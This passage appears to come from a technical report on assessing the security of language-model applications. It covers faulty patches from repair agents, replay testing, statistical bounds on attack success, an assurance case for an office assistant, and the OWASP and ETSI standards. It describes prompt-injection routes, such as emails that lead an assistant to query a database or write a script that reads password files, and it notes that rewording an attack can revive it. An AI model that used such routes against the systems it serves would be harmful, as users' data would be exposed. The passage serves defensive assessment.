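About half of the generated patches pass only the security tests or only the functionality tests. The paper puts the share at 72.3%, but its failure counts show that this percentage leaves out the patches that worked. The agents made 772 attempts to fix the 41 flaws. Of these, 201 succeeded, 102 produced no usable patch, and 469 produced a faulty patch. Among the faulty patches, 219 kept the program working but left it open to at least one attack, and 120 stopped the attacks but broke something else. These two groups total 339 patches, which is 72.3% of the 469 faulty patches and 50.6% of all 670 patches.

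In the paper's failure table, "Security Only" marks patches that failed only the security tests, so they left the program vulnerable.

In the experiment, 420 patches passed all the functionality tests, but 219 of them, more than half, were still exploitable. This should worry a company that accepts any patch that passes its ordinary tests.

One failed repair was in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. A query written by the model could make the SQLite database create files on the server (CVE-2024-12911). The repair agent added a filter for dangerous keywords, which also rejected harmless queries that contained one of those words in a name. The human developers instead used SQLite's permission system, which checks what a query is about to do and blocks forbidden actions.

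In ChuanhuChatGPT, the chat interface that displayed unfiltered HTML, the agent's patch cleaned messages at one point in the code, but some messages reached the screen by another route. The developers' fix cleans every message just before display. In both programs, the lasting repair is at the sink, the operation that uses the model's text. A reviewer of an automatic patch can therefore start by checking whether it restricts that operation or inspects the text.

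### Recorded outputs instead of a live model

None of these tests calls a live model. Where an attack depends on the model's output, the test replays a fixed malicious output and checks what the program does with it. If an attack failed with a live model, the tester couldn't tell whether the patch had worked or the model had happened to refuse that time. Because the replayed output is fixed, adding a warning to the prompt can't help a patch pass the test.

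An assessor can test the office assistant the same way, by passing a harmful database query to the host code as if the model had written it and checking that the database refuses it. The test requires very few resources and gives the same result every time.

Replay doesn't measure how easily an attacker could get a real model to produce the output, which Ma and colleagues treat as a separate problem. They also acknowledge that their recorded outputs can't cover everything a model might write, so a patch could pass and still fail against a different query. Replay also doesn't show that the repaired application works well in practice. For example, a stricter parser might accept all the stored examples but reject a slightly different format used by a later model.

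### When a flaw disappears without a repair

An attack can also stop working because the model has changed. To find real cases for PRISM, Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce every closed prompt-injection vulnerability in OpenClaw's repository with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked. The researchers attribute the other failures to the models' safety training.

They don't say how many vulnerabilities they tried, and they report no test of this explanation. One test would be to run the same attacks on the same code with an older model. If the attacks worked there, the newer models' behavior would be the likely reason they now fail. Even then, the attacks might fail only in their original wording. During the Comet audit, a trivial change of words stopped one attack from working, and rewording could also make an old attack work again.

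Whether such a flaw is fixed depends on where it was. Suppose an email once led the office assistant's model to write a script that read a password file, but the current model refuses to write it. If the tester replays the old script and the code runner still executes it, the flaw is still in the program. The new model has changed only the chance of somebody reaching it, by an unknown amount. An accurate entry in the company's records would list the flaw as open and "not reproduced with this model version". If the code runner can no longer read the file, the company can close the entry, whichever model it uses next.

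Some failures cannot be replayed against a rule to test a fix, because every operation involved was permitted. This is the case when the assistant includes the wrong customer's spending in an answer. Unless the company redesigns the application, a better-trained model may be the only improvement available, but it would only make the failure less frequent, and the company would need to measure the failure rate again for each model.

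Operators can change an application's model without changing its code. GitLab's *AI Gateway*, a set of instructions for its operators, explains how to switch a live product to another model provider during an outage. Changing the default model normally requires a code change and a deployment that takes 30 to 60 minutes, but in an emergency operators can override it with a run-time setting. This is sensible because it keeps the product working, but a security test of the usual model is weak evidence about the substitute. An assessor should ask which models the application can fall back on and test those too.

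Providers may also update a model without changing its name. *AI Model Version Pinning*, a draft control from FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial firms, tells companies to request a specific model version and record it, so that they notice a provider's changes. Pinning can't keep a version available after the provider retires it, but it does let the company know when its old test results stop applying.

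### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose testers send the office assistant 300 malicious emails and none of them triggers an improper database search. If each email had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

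The testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of clean trials, the upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. To be 95% confident that a series of 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the testers would need about 5,840 clean trials. Each trial involves several model calls, so this is expensive, although possible for an important application.

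The trials also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 emails and sent each one ten times, they learned a good deal about those 30 emails but much less about others. In the worst case, where each email either always works or never does, the 300 sends count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%.

More seriously, the bound applies only to emails drawn from the same source as the test emails. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always succeeds and the others never do. Three hundred randomly chosen wordings would miss it 97% of the time, and the testers would correctly report an average success rate below 1%. But an attacker needs only the wording that works and, after finding it, perhaps on another copy of the same model, would succeed every time. More random trials would tighten the bound on the average but provide little information about the worst email.

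If the attempts had been independent, VeriGrey's total after 100 runs against the GPT-4.1 agent would correspond to a success rate of about 1.2% per run, and the black-box fuzzer's to about 0.5%. Both tools attacked the same agent, so the success rate depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the agent.

More recent models resist single attack attempts better. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning tests of July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.4%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 33% chance of at least one success. A persistent attacker's actual chance could be lower, if the few successes all came from one unusual scenario, or higher, because the attacks in the study did not adapt to the model.

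The 1% bound is still useful where nobody is choosing the inputs. If the testers had drawn 300 emails at random from last month's mail, they could estimate how often normal mail causes an improper search. For attacks, they should report the bare result: how many emails they tried, who wrote them, whether the writers could learn from failures, and which model and prompt they tested.

### An assurance case for the office assistant

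An assurance case sets out a security claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two, including the assumptions under which the evidence supports the claim. Many test reports leave out the argument. For example, testers might send 300 malicious emails, find that none succeed, and claim that an email cannot make the assistant leak data. That claim assumes that attackers write the same kinds of email as testers. If the report stated this assumption, readers could reject it.

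For a version of the office assistant with its three original tools, a defensible claim might be:

*Whatever the model outputs, text in an email cannot make the assistant change a customer record or send customer data outside the company, except to the model's provider.*

The exception is necessary because the company uses the model through a provider's interface, so every prompt containing customer data leaves the company. A contract may limit what the provider does with the data, but the tests can't confirm that the provider complies.

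The argument is that the model's output can have an effect only through five parts of the program, and that each of them prevents the harm:

| Part | Why it prevents the harm | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | It never runs any of the text it reads. | Code review; replayed malformed tool calls | The libraries it uses don't run the text either. |
| Mail reader | It can read messages but not send or forward them. | Mailbox permissions; a refused attempt to send | The mail system enforces its permissions. |
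| Database client | Its account can only read, and the database server cannot contact outside addresses. | List of rights; replayed write queries, all refused | Nobody widens the account's rights. |
| Code runner | It has no network connection and holds no passwords. | Settings; failed connection attempts from inside it | The isolation software has no exploitable flaw. |
| Chat window | It shows plain text, without links or images. | Display code; replayed answers that produced no request to a test server | Employees don't send the data out themselves. |

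The table includes the parser because, in the vLLM case, the harm happened before there was a tool call to check. The evidence comes from permissions, code and replayed outputs, so no row depends on the model resisting an injection. The assumption about the isolation software is probably the weakest, because the company can't prove it and has to follow that software's security advisories.

Even if the claim holds, an email could still make the assistant give a misleading answer or show an employee a record they shouldn't see. The company could address the second problem by running each employee's requests with that employee's own database permissions, and then add this protection as another claim. For misleading answers, it can only report a measurement, with the model version and date, and state that it accepts the remaining risk.

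The case should also list the changes that void it:

- A new tool, a connection to an outside tool server or wider permissions voids the main claim until someone has examined the new route.
- A chat window that begins to display links or images voids the last row, even if the developers consider this a cosmetic change.
- An update to the parser, the database or the isolation software means repeating the replay tests for that part.
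- A new model or prompt voids every measured success rate. The main claim survives, because it already assumes that the model's output is hostile.

If a company expects to change models often, it has a practical reason to base as much of its assurance case as possible on the surrounding program.

### What current standards require

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is the closest thing to a checklist for such an assessment. Xygeni's *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026) dates the release of version 1.0 to June 24, 2026. Version 1.0 is still the latest stable version, and 1.01 is in development. The standard contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including one on agents and one on MCP. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is for every AI system, and level 3 is for targets such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least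 level 2 for most systems in production. The recommendation would cover the office assistant because it processes personal data.

The chapter on model changes, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, addresses expired results by requiring a new security evaluation when a hosted model, its version or its routing changes, before the company continues to use it for high-risk work. Logs must also record the exact model identifier that the provider returned, or that it returned none. Both are level 2 requirements. At level 3, an application must stop or obtain explicit approval if the provider reveals too little about which model is running. This is pre-release text, so the final wording may differ.

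In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard, a consultant at the testing company LRQA, lists requirements for agents: limits on how long they may run, human approval of high-impact actions, isolated tools, permission checks during the run and a way to shut the agent down. Beard concludes that AI security is becoming measurable, which goes rather far. An assessor can verify that an approval step exists, but this doesn't establish that the approval screen shows the real action or that employees read it. A fulfilled requirement is evidence in an assurance case, but someone still has to argue how that evidence supports the security claim.

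Version 1 of OWASP's AI Testing Guide describes how to test for problems such as poisoned models, adversarial attacks and privacy breaches, according to Cyber Compliance Watch. In September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems and a new edition of its list of ten risks for language-model applications.

Cyber Compliance Watch also lists NIST IR 8596, a profile that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. OWASP presents AISVS as a source of testable controls for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which deals with governance. Neither NIST document is specifically about agents, so a company that cites them still has to show how it controls tool calls.

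In Europe, the standards body ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as the document is called, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters here:

| Subject | Provision | Force |
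|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Give the AI system only the access to other systems that it needs, and assess the risk. | Shall |
| Settings | Address the security risks of each new setting or configuration option. | Shall |
| Choosing a model | Repeat the evaluations of a released model before using it. | Shall |
| Logs | Record the actions of the system and its users. | Shall |
| Major updates | Test the system again as if it were a new version. | Should |
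| Prompt changes | Keep a log of changes to system prompts. | Should |
| Testers | Use independent security testers with relevant skills. | Should |

A company could therefore meet every requirement without retesting its assistant after a major update, and the standard doesn't define "major". The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the numbered provisions mentions it. Assessors who rely on this standard alone would have to add that threat, the main one for the office assistant, to the threat model themselves. The standard does warn that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls in place.

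For guidance on checking whether a system conforms, the standard refers to a companion document, TS 104 216.

In January, ETSI (2026) also announced TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuous assessment, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. The office assistant's owner could similarly automate part of the assistant's assurance case. A daily job could compare the database account's rights, the tool list, the prompt and the model identifier with their recorded values, rerun the replay tests if any differed, and notify whoever is responsible for the claim.
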